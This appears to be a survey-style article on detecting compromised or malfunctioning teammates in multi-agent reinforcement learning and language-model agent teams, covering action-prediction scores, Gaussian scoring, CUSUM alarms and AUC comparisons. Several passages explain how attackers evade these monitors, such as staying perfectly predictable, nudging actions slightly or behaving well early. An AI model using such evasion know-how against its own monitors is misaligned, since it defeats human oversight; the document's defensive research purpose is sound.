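# Detecting anomalous or malicious teammates from their behavior in multi-agent systems

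## What counts as a misbehaving teammate, and how detectors are judged

A multi-agent system is a group of programs or robots that act in one environment and affect one another's results. Members that share a goal form a team, and the team's result depends on every member doing its part. A member may fail to do its part if, for example, a sensor breaks or an attacker takes control of only that member. Behavior-based detection compares what a teammate does with what a cooperating member would do in its place, and flags the teammate when the difference is too large. Researchers have built such detectors for robot swarms, spacecraft, traffic lights and groups of language models that divide up a job.

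Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2023), in *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ran one of their tests on a team of five agents, one of them controlled by an adversary. The agents walk around an eight-by-eight grid that holds four items of food. The game is called level-based foraging, and *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2020) gives its rules. Every agent and every item has a level. An agent can move in four directions or try to load an item next to it. Loading works only if the levels of the agents trying it together add up to at least the item's level, so a level-2 agent and a level-3 agent can load a level-5 item that neither could load alone. The compromised agent can therefore hurt the team without doing anything dramatic, by arriving late at high-level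 items while its partners waste steps trying to load them.

The other four agents may see very little. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a larger version of the game, on a 20-by-20 grid, in which an agent sees only the agents and food within three cells. It sees a nearby teammate's position and level, but not what that teammate sees. It may also not see the teammate's actions, only its position at each step, so an agent that tries to load food and fails can look the same as one standing idle. All four can notice that food is coming in more slowly than usual, but that could have many causes.

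### Learning together, acting apart

The agents on the grid learned their behavior through cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and gradually learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing its next action based on what it has observed so far. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) formalizes the cooperative case. At each step the world is in some state s, and every agent receives its own partial observation and picks an action. The agents' combined actions, called the joint action a, move the world to a new state, and the whole team receives a single reward R(s, a). Agent i's policy πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) is the probability of each of its actions given hᵢ, the history of its own observations and actions.

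An observer cannot tell from the shared reward alone whose action lowered it. Each agent also sees a different part of the world, so a move that looks absurd to one agent may be a sensible response to food that only the agent making it can see.

In centralized training with decentralized execution, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as the dominant approach to cooperative problems, the learning algorithm may use the true state and every agent's actions during training, but afterwards each agent acts only on its own observations and whatever messages the design allows. To build a detector, engineers can record what one agent observes and what another does during training, while the team is presumably healthy, and fit a model that predicts the second agent's actions from the first agent's observations. Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) suggested a related defense in *On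 the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, in which each agent would estimate what its teammates value and use the estimate to spot malicious ones.

In teams of language models, an observer watches text and tool use instead of movement. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 197 works on the security of such systems, require a system to have at least two separately addressable participants that can affect one another through messages, shared state, collective decisions or delegated actions. The same model may run all of them. In one of the most widely used designs, according to *InconLens* (2026), a central orchestrator splits the user's request among specialized workers and monitors their progress. Developers often assign the agents roles in written instructions rather than training them together, so there may be no ready-made model of how each one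 normally behaves.

### Whether, who and why

Detection is finding out whether anything is wrong. Identification is finding out which agent is responsible, and diagnosis is finding out why. (Control engineers use the second word differently: in *Information-Driven Fault Detection and Identification for Multi-Agent Spacecraft Systems* (2025), fault identification determines the type and magnitude of a fault.)

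*Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring* (Kaminka and Tambe, 2011) describes an incident that shows how much the three can differ. Three simulated helicopter pilots were to fly to a waypoint, where two of them, the attackers, would land and wait while the third scouted ahead. One attacker's sensor failed, so it didn't detect the waypoint and flew on with the scout. Human observers typically saw quickly that something was wrong in such cases, but didn't know what it was. The pilots noticed nothing because none of them had received a message suggesting that the team was no longer coordinated. To identify the failed attacker, an observer has to know the pilots' roles. Two helicopters flew on and one landed, so an observer that flagged the odd one out would have accused the attacker that was doing its job.

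A drop in reward is the obvious sign of trouble in a learned team, but it may not show where the trouble started. In *BARD-MARL*, a study of learned traffic-light controllers, Murimi (2026) points out that a poor reward at one intersection may come from congestion that began elsewhere. An agent could instead check whether its own observations have become unusual. In *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2025) tested this check as a baseline in two simulated tasks, where it did only slightly better than chance even against the most damaging attack. Even if it had worked, it could not have identified the teammate responsible.

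Researchers have directly measured identification in language-model teams. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected failure logs from 127 of these systems and tested how well automated methods could find the responsible agent and the decisive step. The best method found the agent in 53.5% of cases, and the highest accuracy for the step was 14.2%. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, reached 65.9% for the agent and 30.3% for the step on a different set of 220 failures, using complete records that included the inputs each agent had received. When they removed the inputs and the description of the system, the same method fell to about 54% and 17%. None of these figures measures detection, because every task was already known to have failed.

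They also depend on a convention for assigning blame. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a later agent, whose job is to check facts, lets it through. Chen and colleagues hold the checker responsible because the team could still have recovered until then, though one could reasonably blame the agent that invented the fact. Even with a shared rule, their expert annotators did not always agree at first. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect, was 0.72 on which agent was responsible and 0.64 on which step.

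A team can also try to tolerate bad members without identifying them. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) proposes learning a joint policy that does this. ("Byzantine" is the distributed computing term for a component that may behave in any way.) Kazari and colleagues object that robust training reduces the damage but leaves the team unaware of the attack, and so unable to remove anyone.

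### Why a teammate might deviate

The possible causes run from bad luck to malice:

- A hardware or software fault. A jammed wheel or a bug makes the agent repeat one move.
- Incompetence. The agent is following its policy faithfully, but training never prepared it for this situation.
- A different convention. The agent is competent and expects partners to go for the nearest item first, while the other four learned to start with the heaviest.
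- Altered observations. An attacker feeds the agent false inputs, so that it sees food where there is none. Its own policy still chooses the actions.
- Takeover. An attacker chooses the actions and the agent's policy no longer matters.
- Hostile design. Someone built or trained the agent to harm the team from the start.

Prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that a language model reads and obeys as an instruction, falls somewhere between altered observations and takeover. An agent can also behave unusually when nothing is wrong with it. Bossens, Ramchurn and Tarapore (2022), in *Resilient robot teams*, warn that a robot may stand out from its neighbors only because the floor under it is slippery or an obstacle is in its way.

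A jammed wheel calls for a repair and a takeover calls for a firmer response, but the causes are hard to tell apart, and most detectors don't try. Instead, they define misbehavior as deviation from normal behavior. Kazari and colleagues call a teammate's behavior normal if it results from following the policy that the teammate learned, and abnormal otherwise. This definition is easy to test, but it labels a teammate abnormal for happening upon a better route to the food, and it treats an agent designed to be hostile as normal if the agent was already on the team when engineers recorded normal behavior. Yang and colleagues count a change in behavior as a security failure only when it violates a stated protected property or boundary. This is closer to what a team cares about, though someone has to write down the property or boundary first.

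### False observations and hijacked actions

Suppose the compromised agent steps west when food lies to the east. The attacker may have altered its input so that the food appeared to be in the west, in which case the policy chose correctly for that input, or may have bypassed the policy and sent the command "west" directly. The other four agents see the same step in both cases.

*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) shows that altering what an agent observes is equivalent to changing its policy. Let π be the victim's policy, and let h be the attacker's alteration, which replaces the true state s with a false one, h(s). The victim then acts according to π(· | h(s)), which is the same as following some other policy π′ in the true state, with π′(· | s) = π(· | h(s)). An attacker that overwrites actions also replaces π with some π′. In both cases a team member is running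 the wrong policy, so a detector that monitors actions can cover both attacks without having to distinguish them.

Despite the equivalence, an attacker with full control of the victim's actions can make it do anything, while one who can alter its observations only slightly is limited to what π would do on slightly altered inputs. A move that π would never make on any plausible input therefore points to a takeover. An observer could draw that conclusion only by knowing π and having a good idea of what the victim was seeing.

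The way an agent misbehaves may hint at whether its observations or its actions were attacked. In *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022) looked at replays of attacks in a combat game. Agents with altered observations still seemed to be trying to play normally, but their play was chaotic. An agent with hijacked actions hid behind its teammates while they fought. This difference probably reflects what each attacker had learned to do more than whether it altered observations or actions, since an attacker controlling the actions could also produce chaotic play.

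### Scoring the detectors

Many detectors summarize a teammate's behavior as a score that they update as it acts, and raise a flag when the score crosses a threshold. One example is a normality score, which measures how well the teammate's actual actions fit the predicted ones, so lower scores are more suspicious. In a hypothetical test, the grid game is played for ten episodes of 50 steps each, and in five of them an adversary takes over one agent at step 10. The detector raises a flag when the normality score drops below −1.5.

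| Episode | Attacked? | Lowest score | Step of flag | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | −0.4 | None | Correct silence |
| B | No | −0.7 | None | Correct silence |
| C | No | −0.9 | None | Correct silence |
| D | No | −1.1 | None | Correct silence |
| E | No | −1.8 | 33 | False alarm |
| F | Yes | −3.0 | 14 | Caught |
| G | Yes | −2.6 | 18 | Caught |
| H | Yes | −1.7 | 28 | Caught |
| I | Yes | −1.4 | None | Missed |
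| J | Yes | −0.8 | None | Missed |

The true-positive rate is the share of attacked episodes in which the detector raises a flag, here three in five, or 60%. The false-positive rate is the share of clean episodes in which it raises one, here one in five, or 20%. A stricter threshold of −2 would remove the false alarm but miss the attack in episode H, giving a true-positive rate of 40% and a false-positive rate of 0%. A looser threshold of −1 would raise the rates to 80% and 40%.

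AUC is the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen attacked episode looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. The table contains 25 such pairs, and the attacked episode looks more suspicious in 20 of them, so the AUC is 0.8. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. AUC averages over all thresholds, including ones that no team would tolerate. It also doesn't account for how common attacks are, and when they are rare, most flags can be false even with a respectable AUC.

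Detection delay is the time from the start of the misbehavior to the flag. The three caught attacks took 4, 8 and 18 steps to flag, an average of 10. Kazari and colleagues (2023) count the delay for a missed attack as running to the end of the episode, so the two missed attacks would add two delays of 40 steps and raise the average to 22. Kazari and colleagues (2025) average over detected attacks only, which leaves it at 10. Delays from the two papers are therefore not comparable, and the later convention makes a detector that catches only crude attacks look fast.

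AUC figures can also differ in what they count. Kazari and colleagues count episodes, while Murimi ranks the agents within a network. For a grid of 25 intersections where 10% of the agents receive inverted traffic readings, Murimi reports an AUC of 0.843, meaning a bad agent has an 84.3% chance of ranking above an honest one. Murimi also gives the detector the true share of bad agents, and it flags exactly that many. This tests identification more than detection, because the detector never has to determine whether an attack is under way.

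### What most methods assume

Nearly every method needs a clean record of normal behavior. For learned teams, this usually comes from running the finished policies with no attacker present. For language-model agents, *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) compares an agent's activations, the numerical values inside the model as it works, with a prototype built from agents known to be normal. The method can update the prototype using agents that passed earlier checks, with a smoothing term to limit the damage if one of them was compromised. A record can also become outdated if teammates keep learning after deployment or a developer replaces their underlying model, because honest behavior then drifts away from what was recorded.

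A second common assumption is that few members are compromised. Both papers by Kazari and colleagues model a single victim, although the later one also tests two at once and finds the strongest attack just as easy to detect, since the method scores each teammate separately. Murimi's experiments compromise up to 30% of members. Methods that compare teammates with one another, or let them vote, are more vulnerable to a large group of bad members. Yang and colleagues note that in open systems, where agents can join or create new agents mid-task, the share of malicious members means little unless membership is defined first.

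The observer must also be able to see what its teammates do. In the 2025 paper, an agent is an "observable neighbor" of another if the second can access the first's actions, either directly or by inferring them from changes in position. Every agent must have at least one teammate that can observe it in this way. On the grid, an agent that wandered out of everyone's range would break this condition. The observer's own view must also contain some information about whatever the teammate is responding to, or the observer has nothing to base a prediction on. Some compromises never show in behavior. Bossens and colleagues describe a scheme in which robots must exchange cryptographic proofs of their integrity before they cooperate, which can expose a robot under attack even while it behaves correctly.

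## Scoring a teammate against its predicted actions

An observer that has watched a teammate through thousands of normal episodes can often predict its next action. If once-accurate predictions start to fail, the teammate has probably changed. Kazari and colleagues used this idea in their 2023 detector for teams whose members choose from a short list of actions. Their 2025 detector extends it to continuous actions, such as the force a robot applies to a joint.

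Detectors for single agents often predict the next state of the environment instead. One baseline in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts the next state from the current state and the agent's action. Its score is the standardized gap between the predicted state and the one that followed. Such a model can detect a slippery floor or a weak motor, but not a bad decision. If a forager walks away from the food, it still ends up where the model predicts, because the model is given the action. To judge the decision, an observer has to predict the action.

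### From healthy episodes to a score

Engineers first train the team and freeze its policies, so that each agent's response to a given history no longer changes. They then run the team with no attacker present and record the observer's history and the teammate's action at every step. They use these records to train a classifier that predicts the teammate's action from the observer's history. The classifier is a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, and it outputs a probability for every action open to the teammate. Kazari and colleagues trained their predictors on 20,000 episodes, with a separate network for each teammate.

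In deployment, the observer compares each prediction with what the teammate does. Let pₜ(a) be the predicted probability that the teammate takes action a at step t, and let aₜ be the action it actually takes. The score for that step is

zₜ = log( pₜ(aₜ) / maxₐ pₜ(a) ),

the logarithm of the probability of the action taken, divided by the probability of the likeliest action. The normality score is the average of zₜ over the last w steps, or over all steps so far if there have been fewer than w. The observer flags the teammate as soon as this average falls below a threshold. For their main accuracy figures, Kazari and colleagues let the window cover the whole episode so far.

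Dividing by the highest predicted probability accounts for how confident the prediction was. When five actions are equally likely, each has a probability of only 0.2, but none of them is suspicious. The highest probability is also 0.2, so the ratio is 1 and the score is 0, whichever action the teammate takes.

The observer needs neither the teammate's observations nor a copy of its policy, and the engineers need no examples of attacks. An earlier detector, described in *LSTM-Based Anomalous Behavior Detection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lischke, Rahman and colleagues, 2022), required much more. It combined two long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, a type of recurrent network. The first was trained on an even mix of clean and attacked data to classify behavior as normal or anomalous. If it classified the behavior as normal, the second predicted each agent's actions and rejected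 any action whose predicted probability was too low. In games with five actions, the cutoff was 0.10, half the probability of picking a given action at random. Both networks used the states and actions of all the agents, which a single forager with a narrow view would not have.

The LSTM detector found most attacks, but many of its alarms were false. When the attacker was active for a quarter of the episode and fully knew the victim's policy, between 28% and 39% of the flagged data points were real anomalies, depending on the game. Lischke and colleagues attribute the low precision to training on balanced data and testing on data where attacks were rarer. A predictor trained only on healthy behavior avoids that mismatch, though it still needs a well-chosen threshold.

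### A worked example

Suppose a forager is standing next to some food, and the observer's network produces the following prediction. The scores use natural logarithms.

| Teammate's action | Predicted probability | Score for the step |
|---|---|---|
| Load the food | 0.60 | 0 |
| Step north | 0.20 | −1.10 |
| Step east | 0.10 | −1.79 |
| Step south | 0.05 | −2.48 |
| Step west | 0.05 | −2.48 |

If the prediction is right, an honest teammate loads the food 60% of the time, steps north 20% of the time, and so on. Its average score, weighted by these probabilities, is about −0.65. A compromised agent that picks among the five actions at random averages about −1.57.

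A single step is weak evidence, because an honest teammate steps south or west one time in ten. The standard deviation of its score at each step is about 0.87, nearly as large as the gap of 0.92 between the two agents' averages. If the same prediction held for 25 steps and the steps were independent, the standard deviation of the average would shrink to about 0.17, and the two agents would be easy to tell apart. Real steps are not independent, so the standard deviation usually shrinks more slowly.

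An honest teammate's average score also depends on the prediction. Suppose the network gives loading a probability of 0.96 and each of the other four actions 0.01. An honest teammate then averages about −0.18 and a random one about −3.65. If the network gives all five actions a probability of 0.2, both average 0. A fixed threshold of −0.5 would work well for the confident prediction, but it would eventually flag an honest teammate under the prediction in the table and would never flag anyone under the uniform one.

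Kazari and colleagues encountered the uniform case in Tag, a game in which three predators chase one prey. The predators' first few moves are so hard to predict that the scores stay near 0 whether or not an attack is under way. The 2023 detector does not correct for the moving average, although the observer could do so by calculating from the prediction what an honest teammate should score and subtracting that at each step.

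It also has no defense against a teammate that is too predictable. An agent that always takes the likeliest action scores 0 at every step, which is the highest possible score and better than the honest average of −0.65. This is usually harmless, because the likeliest action is usually a sensible one. But the observer calculates the probabilities from its own view. It may expect the teammate to keep trying to load a heavy item, unaware that the partner needed to lift it has walked off. A compromised agent could go on trying, waste the rest of the episode and look perfectly normal. (A later section covers attackers who learn to exploit the score.)

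### Continuous actions

A two-legged walking robot with two motorized joints in each leg chooses four forces at every step, each from a continuous range. To reuse the 2023 method, engineers would have to divide each range into intervals and treat every combination as a separate action with its own network output. With only three intervals per dimension, a five-dimensional action has 3⁵ = 243 combinations and a nine-dimensional one has 19,683.

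The detector that Kazari and colleagues published in 2025 instead predicts a multivariate Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in as many dimensions as the action has. The network outputs the mean μ, which is the action predicted to be most likely, and a triangular matrix L. This takes 20 outputs for a five-dimensional action and 54 for a nine-dimensional one. The detector then calculates the covariance matrix as Σ = LLᵀ, which guarantees that it is valid. Σ gives the expected spread in each dimension and the correlations between dimensions.

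The score has the same form as before, with probability densities in place of probabilities. A Gaussian density is highest at its mean, so dividing by the maximum cancels everything except the exponent:

z = −½ (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ).

The expression without the factor of −½ is the squared Mahalanobis distance between the action and the prediction. It measures how far the action lies from the predicted mean relative to the predicted spread, so an error counts for less when the network predicts a wider spread.

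Unlike the discrete score, this one has an honest average that doesn't move. Let d be the number of action dimensions, and suppose the teammate's action really does follow the predicted Gaussian. The expected score is then −d/2. To prove this, Kazari and colleagues use the fact that a single number equals its own trace (the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries) and that matrices can change places cyclically inside a trace:

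E[z] = −½ E[ tr( Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)(a − μ)ᵀ ) ] = −½ tr( Σ⁻¹ Σ ) = −½ tr(I) = −d/2.

The middle step holds because the expected value of (a − μ)(a − μ)ᵀ is the covariance matrix Σ by definition. For the variance, they rescale the error to x = Σ^(−½)(a − μ), whose d components are independent standard normal variables. Then z = −½ xᵀx. The expected value of (xᵀx)² is d² + 2d, so

Var(z) = ¼(d² + 2d) − (d/2)² = d/2.

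For the walking robot, with d = 4, an honest teammate's score should average −2 with a standard deviation of about 1.41 at each step, however certain or uncertain the predictions are. An average well above −2 is suspicious too, because it means the teammate follows the predictions more closely than an honest one would. The 2025 detector therefore checks for shifts in both directions using CUSUM, an alarm procedure explained in the next section.

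### Why correlations between dimensions matter

Suppose a teammate has two thrusters that it nearly always fires together. Their settings each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the correlation between the two settings is 0.9. Firing both at +1 scores about −0.53, which is unremarkable because an honest teammate averages −1. Firing one at +1 and the other at −1 scores −10.

A simpler model could predict each thruster's setting separately, assuming the two are independent. It would give both actions a score of −1, because each setting is ordinary on its own. An attacker that chose the two settings at random would often produce mismatched pairs, and the simpler model would not detect the mismatch.

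Kazari and colleagues tested this by having an attacker choose the victim's actions uniformly at random. In a continuous version of Tag with five-dimensional actions, the full Gaussian reached an AUC of 0.84, while the version with independent dimensions reached 0.53, close to guessing. For the walking robots, the AUCs were 0.99 and 0.73. In World Comm, a game in which one team chases another that can hide in forests, they were 0.67 and 0.55. Beta and Dirichlet distributions scored between 0.50 and 0.54 in all three games.

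### Accuracy against attackers who ignore the detector

Kazari and colleagues tested the 2023 detector in the foraging game, Tag and two battles from the video game StarCraft II. They used two attacks, neither of which tried to avoid detection. In one, the adversary took over the victim's actions, using a policy trained with reinforcement learning to reduce the team's reward as much as possible. In the other, it made small changes to the victim's observations to steer the victim's own policy toward harmful actions. The researchers evaluated 400 episodes per attack and counted an attack as detected once any uncompromised agent raised a flag.

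| Game | Team | AUC, hijacked actions | AUC, altered observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II, smaller battle | 5 units | 1 | 0.999 |
| StarCraft II, larger battle | 10 units | 1 | 0.999 |
| Tag | 3 predators | 0.980 | 0.960 |
| Foraging | 5 agents | 0.979 | 0.873 |

StarCraft units have more than ten actions, and the predictor assigns some of them almost zero probability. A hijacker that isn't trying to hide is likely to pick one of these eventually, which sharply lowers its score. Tag has only five actions, so a harmful action is more likely to be one that an honest predator might also take.

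Kazari and colleagues tested the 2025 detector in four games with continuous actions. In Multiwalker, five walking robots carry a package together. Tag again has three predators, and World Comm has four. In Pistonball, ten pistons in a row move up and down to push a ball along, and each sees only an image of its surroundings. The researchers trained the predictors on 5,000 episodes for Multiwalker and Pistonball and 20,000 for Tag and World Comm, then evaluated the detector on 500 episodes per attack.

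The tests included hijacked actions, random actions, and a subtler attack that shifted each of the victim's actions slightly in the direction that lowered the victim's own estimate of their value. The table compares the Gaussian detector with the 2023 detector applied to actions divided into intervals. Its last column gives the team's loss of reward under each attack as a share of the loss under hijacking.

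| Game | Attack | AUC, Gaussian | AUC, intervals | Relative damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiwalker | Hijacked | 0.996 | 0.972 | 100% |
| | Random | 0.995 | 0.855 | 66% |
| | Nudged | 0.674 | 0.566 | 32% |
| Tag | Hijacked | 0.993 | 0.948 | 100% |
| | Random | 0.843 | 0.893 | 91% |
| | Nudged | 0.653 | 0.858 | 31% |
| World Comm | Hijacked | 0.995 | 0.821 | 100% |
| | Random | 0.677 | 0.713 | 66% |
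| | Nudged | 0.884 | 0.913 | 27% |
| Pistonball | Hijacked | 0.999 | 0.758 | 100% |
| | Random | 0.997 | 0.970 | 18% |
| | Nudged | 0.581 | 0.554 | 9% |

The Gaussian detector is nearly perfect against hijacking in every game. Kazari and colleagues conclude that only attacks with very limited impact can partly escape it, which fits the Pistonball results well but the World Comm results less well. They call the damage from random actions in World Comm negligible, but those actions cut the team's average reward from 37.6 to 30.4, about two thirds of the loss that hijacking caused, and the detector's AUC was only 0.677.

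The older method does better against random and nudged actions in both Tag and World Comm. Kazari and colleagues suggest that a small nudge can push an action into a different interval, to which the older method may assign a much lower probability, while the Gaussian score barely changes.

Some of the Gaussian detector's advantage also comes from its alarm procedure. When Kazari and colleagues replaced CUSUM with the windowed average from 2023, the AUC against random actions fell to 0.68 in Multiwalker and 0.83 in Pistonball, below the older method's 0.855 and 0.970. The AUC against hijacking stayed at 0.97 or higher in all four games, so better prediction seems to explain the advantage against that attack.

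With two victims at once, a detection counted only when observers had flagged both. Even under this stricter test, the AUC in Multiwalker was 0.998 for hijacked actions and 0.997 for random actions. In Pistonball, it was 0.997 for hijacked actions and 0.983 for random ones. A second victim could still affect the first one's score indirectly, by pushing the team into situations absent from the healthy training episodes.

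A single victim can do the same, which may make identification harder. If one robot drops its end of the package, its honest neighbors will react in ways the predictors were rarely or never trained on, and the neighbors' scores may also fall. The false-positive rates behind these AUC figures come only from clean episodes, so they don't count honest teammates that an observer flags while another teammate is under attack.

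### The number of predictors

If every agent watches every other, a team of K agents needs K(K − 1) predictors, which is 20 for five foragers and 90 for a team of ten. Restricting who watches whom reduces this number. The ten pistons need 18 because each watches only its immediate neighbors.

Kazari and colleagues also trained one predictor per watched teammate and gave a copy to all its observers, which reduces the number of predictors to K. Accuracy hardly changed. The AUC against hijacking stayed above 0.99 in all four games. Against random actions, it fell from 0.843 to 0.817 in Tag and rose from 0.677 to 0.713 in World Comm, perhaps because a shared network learns from every observer's records. Sharing works only if all the observers receive observations of the same size and similar layout, which might rule out a team that mixes drones with ground vehicles.

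### Where prediction fails

When the observer's view contains nothing about the teammate's situation, the best possible prediction is how often the teammate takes each action overall. The observer could still catch a forager that only walked north, but not one that kept the usual mix of actions and took them at the wrong moments. Kazari and colleagues give weakly correlated observations as one possible reason for the 2023 detector's poor results against adaptive attackers in the foraging game.

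If the observer can't see its teammates' actions, the team could instead learn to tolerate bad members, as *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* proposes. That method doesn't estimate which actions the compromised agents actually took.

Kazari and colleagues suggest that a central detector may be necessary where individual agents' views are too narrow. Murimi's central detector for traffic lights uses no predictors. After a run, it sorts everything the intersections observed into eight typical situations and draws a graph for each intersection, showing which situations and actions tended to follow one another. It then looks for intersections whose graphs are unlike the rest. It can also use the link weights from the agents' learned communication system as evidence.

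This approach doesn't need a record of clean behavior, but its accuracy varies widely. The combined version reached an AUC of 0.982 on a grid of 100 intersections with a tenth of the lights stuck on one signal. Its average AUC over four kinds of attack and three shares of bad agents was 0.727, and on a grid of 25 intersections it was 0.581.

Teams that depend on very precise coordination are also hard to protect. Kazari and colleagues point out that a small change in one agent's policy can greatly harm such a team while barely affecting the agent's score. Better predictions would help only up to a point, because an honest teammate's behavior varies too. In *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, Kazari and Dán (2026) later turned to training teams that perform well even when a member pursues an unknown hostile objective. Their method outperformed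 existing robust training methods against a wide variety of attacks.

#### Several equally good actions

The discrete detector can handle a teammate that has two equally good options. If going left and going right each have a probability of 0.45, both score 0. A single Gaussian can't represent both options as peaks because it has only one. Suppose an honest teammate steers around an obstacle by choosing −1 (left) or +1 (right) equally often. The best-fitting Gaussian has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the most likely action under it is to drive straight into the obstacle. Driving into the obstacle scores 0, while going left or right scores −0.5.

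Kazari and colleagues acknowledge that predictions with several peaks would be a problem. To check for this in their games, they compared the average score of honest teammates with −d/2. The two were close, at −2.010 against −2 in Multiwalker, −2.490 against −2.5 in Tag, −4.441 against −4.5 in World Comm and −0.508 against −0.5 in Pistonball. They take this as support for the Gaussian approximation.

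An honest average of −d/2 is weaker support for the Gaussian model than it looks, because the proof requires only the correct mean and covariance, not a Gaussian distribution. In the obstacle example, the honest average is exactly −0.5, the formula's value for one dimension, even though a Gaussian describes the teammate's actions very poorly. The variance would be a better test. It should be 0.5 for a one-dimensional Gaussian, but it is 0 in the example because both honest choices get the same score.

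#### Policies that keep learning

If the agents keep learning after deployment, the predictors become outdated and honest agents begin to look compromised. Engineers could retrain the predictors regularly, but this risks training them to treat an attacker's behavior as normal.

*BE-CTDE* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by comparing each agent with the team's current policy instead of a learned prediction. The agents cross a crowded grid to reach individual goals, and all run the same policy, which is still in training. Every 32 steps, a trusted coordinator records what each agent observes and computes the policy's most probable move for that observation. The agent's residual is the distance between the cell this move would have led to and the cell the agent actually entered. At the end of the episode, the coordinator adds up each agent's residuals and flags any agent whose total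 is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the group's average.

Even honest agents have some residual, because they may sample from the policy's probabilities instead of always making the most probable move. Comparing agents with one another allows for this, but compromised agents raise the average and spread that the coordinator judges them against. Huang and colleagues prove that with n agents and a threshold of k standard deviations, the coordinator can flag at most ⌈n/(1 + k²)⌉ − 1 agents at once, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With eight agents and k = 1.5 the limit is two, so catching all three or five adversaries in their training runs would take more than one episode.

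The method also assumes that the recorded observations are genuine. If an attacker alters what an agent observes, the policy will predict the same mistaken action the agent takes, so the residual will be small. A detector that predicts actions from another agent's observations can catch this attack, as the 2023 results show.

Huang and colleagues report the team's task performance but no AUC for the detector. With three adversaries among eight agents, all the honest agents reached their goals in every test episode when flags reduced an agent's influence on training. With no defense, that never happened. But a version that recorded flags without acting on them also succeeded in 96% or 97% of episodes, so most of the improvement must have come from something other than acting on the flags.

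## Turning scores into alarms: thresholds, delay and false positives

A teammate's normality score changes at every step, so after each one the observer has to decide whether to flag the teammate or keep watching. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2011), in *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection*, explain that an observer trying to catch every change quickly will raise many false alarms, while trying too hard to avoid them delays detection. A stopping rule, set in advance, uses the scores so far to determine the step at which the observer raises a flag.

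Running an ordinary significance test after every step produces too many false alarms. A 5% false-positive rate holds only if the observer runs the test once, on a fixed amount of data. Each further run is another chance for a false positive. *Betting on Equilibrium* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) compares this to p-hacking, in which a researcher keeps analyzing the data until something looks significant.

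### Windows and averages

The simplest stopping rule uses only the latest score. Factories have long used a rule of this kind, the Shewhart chart, for quality control. According to *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021), it gives the best chance of catching a change at the step it happens, but it ignores earlier evidence. This hurts detection most when the change is small.

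Averaging the last few scores uses more of the evidence. Suppose the walking robot from the previous section, whose honest scores average −2 with a standard deviation of 1.41, averages −4 under attack. Suppose also that the scores are independent and that the engineers set the threshold below −2 by three standard deviations of the windowed average. The table shows how long an attack has to last before the windowed average would typically cross the threshold.

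| Window length | Threshold | Steps of attack needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −5.00 | Never, on average |
| 5 | −3.90 | 5 |
| 20 | −2.95 | 10 |
| 100 | −2.42 | 22 |

A short window gives a noisy average, so engineers must set a low threshold. With a window of two steps, the threshold is below the average score under attack, so only an unusually bad pair of scores would fall below it. With a long window, the threshold can be close to −2, but old honest scores are slow to drop out. The best length depends on the strength of the attack, which nobody knows beforehand. In the larger StarCraft II battle, Kazari and colleagues held the false-positive rate at 1% and found that short windows led to long delays.

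An average over the whole episode never drops old scores, so a teammate can delay detection by behaving well early on. If the threshold is −2.5, the average takes about 10 steps to reach it when the attack begins after 30 honest steps, and about 30 steps when the attack begins after 90.

### CUSUM

CUSUM (cumulative sum) doesn't require the observer to choose a window. E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for industrial inspection. The observer keeps a running total of the evidence against the teammate and resets it to zero whenever it would become negative, so the teammate can't build up credit through good behavior.

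The 2025 detector by Kazari and colleagues uses a two-sided version. Let zₜ be the score at step t, m its honest average and σ its honest standard deviation. The observer keeps two totals, both starting at zero:

c⁺ₜ = max{0, c⁺ₜ₋₁ + (zₜ − m)/σ − k}

c⁻ₜ = max{0, c⁻ₜ₋₁ + (m − zₜ)/σ − k}

The first total grows when scores are too high and the second when they are too low. Subtracting a constant k, called the slack, at every step keeps ordinary variation from accumulating. The observer flags the teammate when either total exceeds a threshold h.

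For the walking robot, m = −2 and σ = 1.41. With a slack of 0.5 and a threshold of 8, one honest score of −3.5 raises the lower total from 0 to 0.56, and a score of −1 at the next step returns it to 0. Under attack, the average score of −4 is 1.41 standard deviations below m, so the total grows by about 1.41 − 0.5 = 0.91 per step. It passes the threshold after about nine steps, however long the robot behaved well beforehand.

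A single very unlikely action can trigger a flag immediately, because any score below about −14 adds more than 8 at once. The upper total grows more slowly, by at most 0.91 per step, because no score can exceed 0. A compromised robot that always took the most likely action would score 0 every time, which the 2023 detector would have counted as a perfect score, but this observer would flag it after nine steps.

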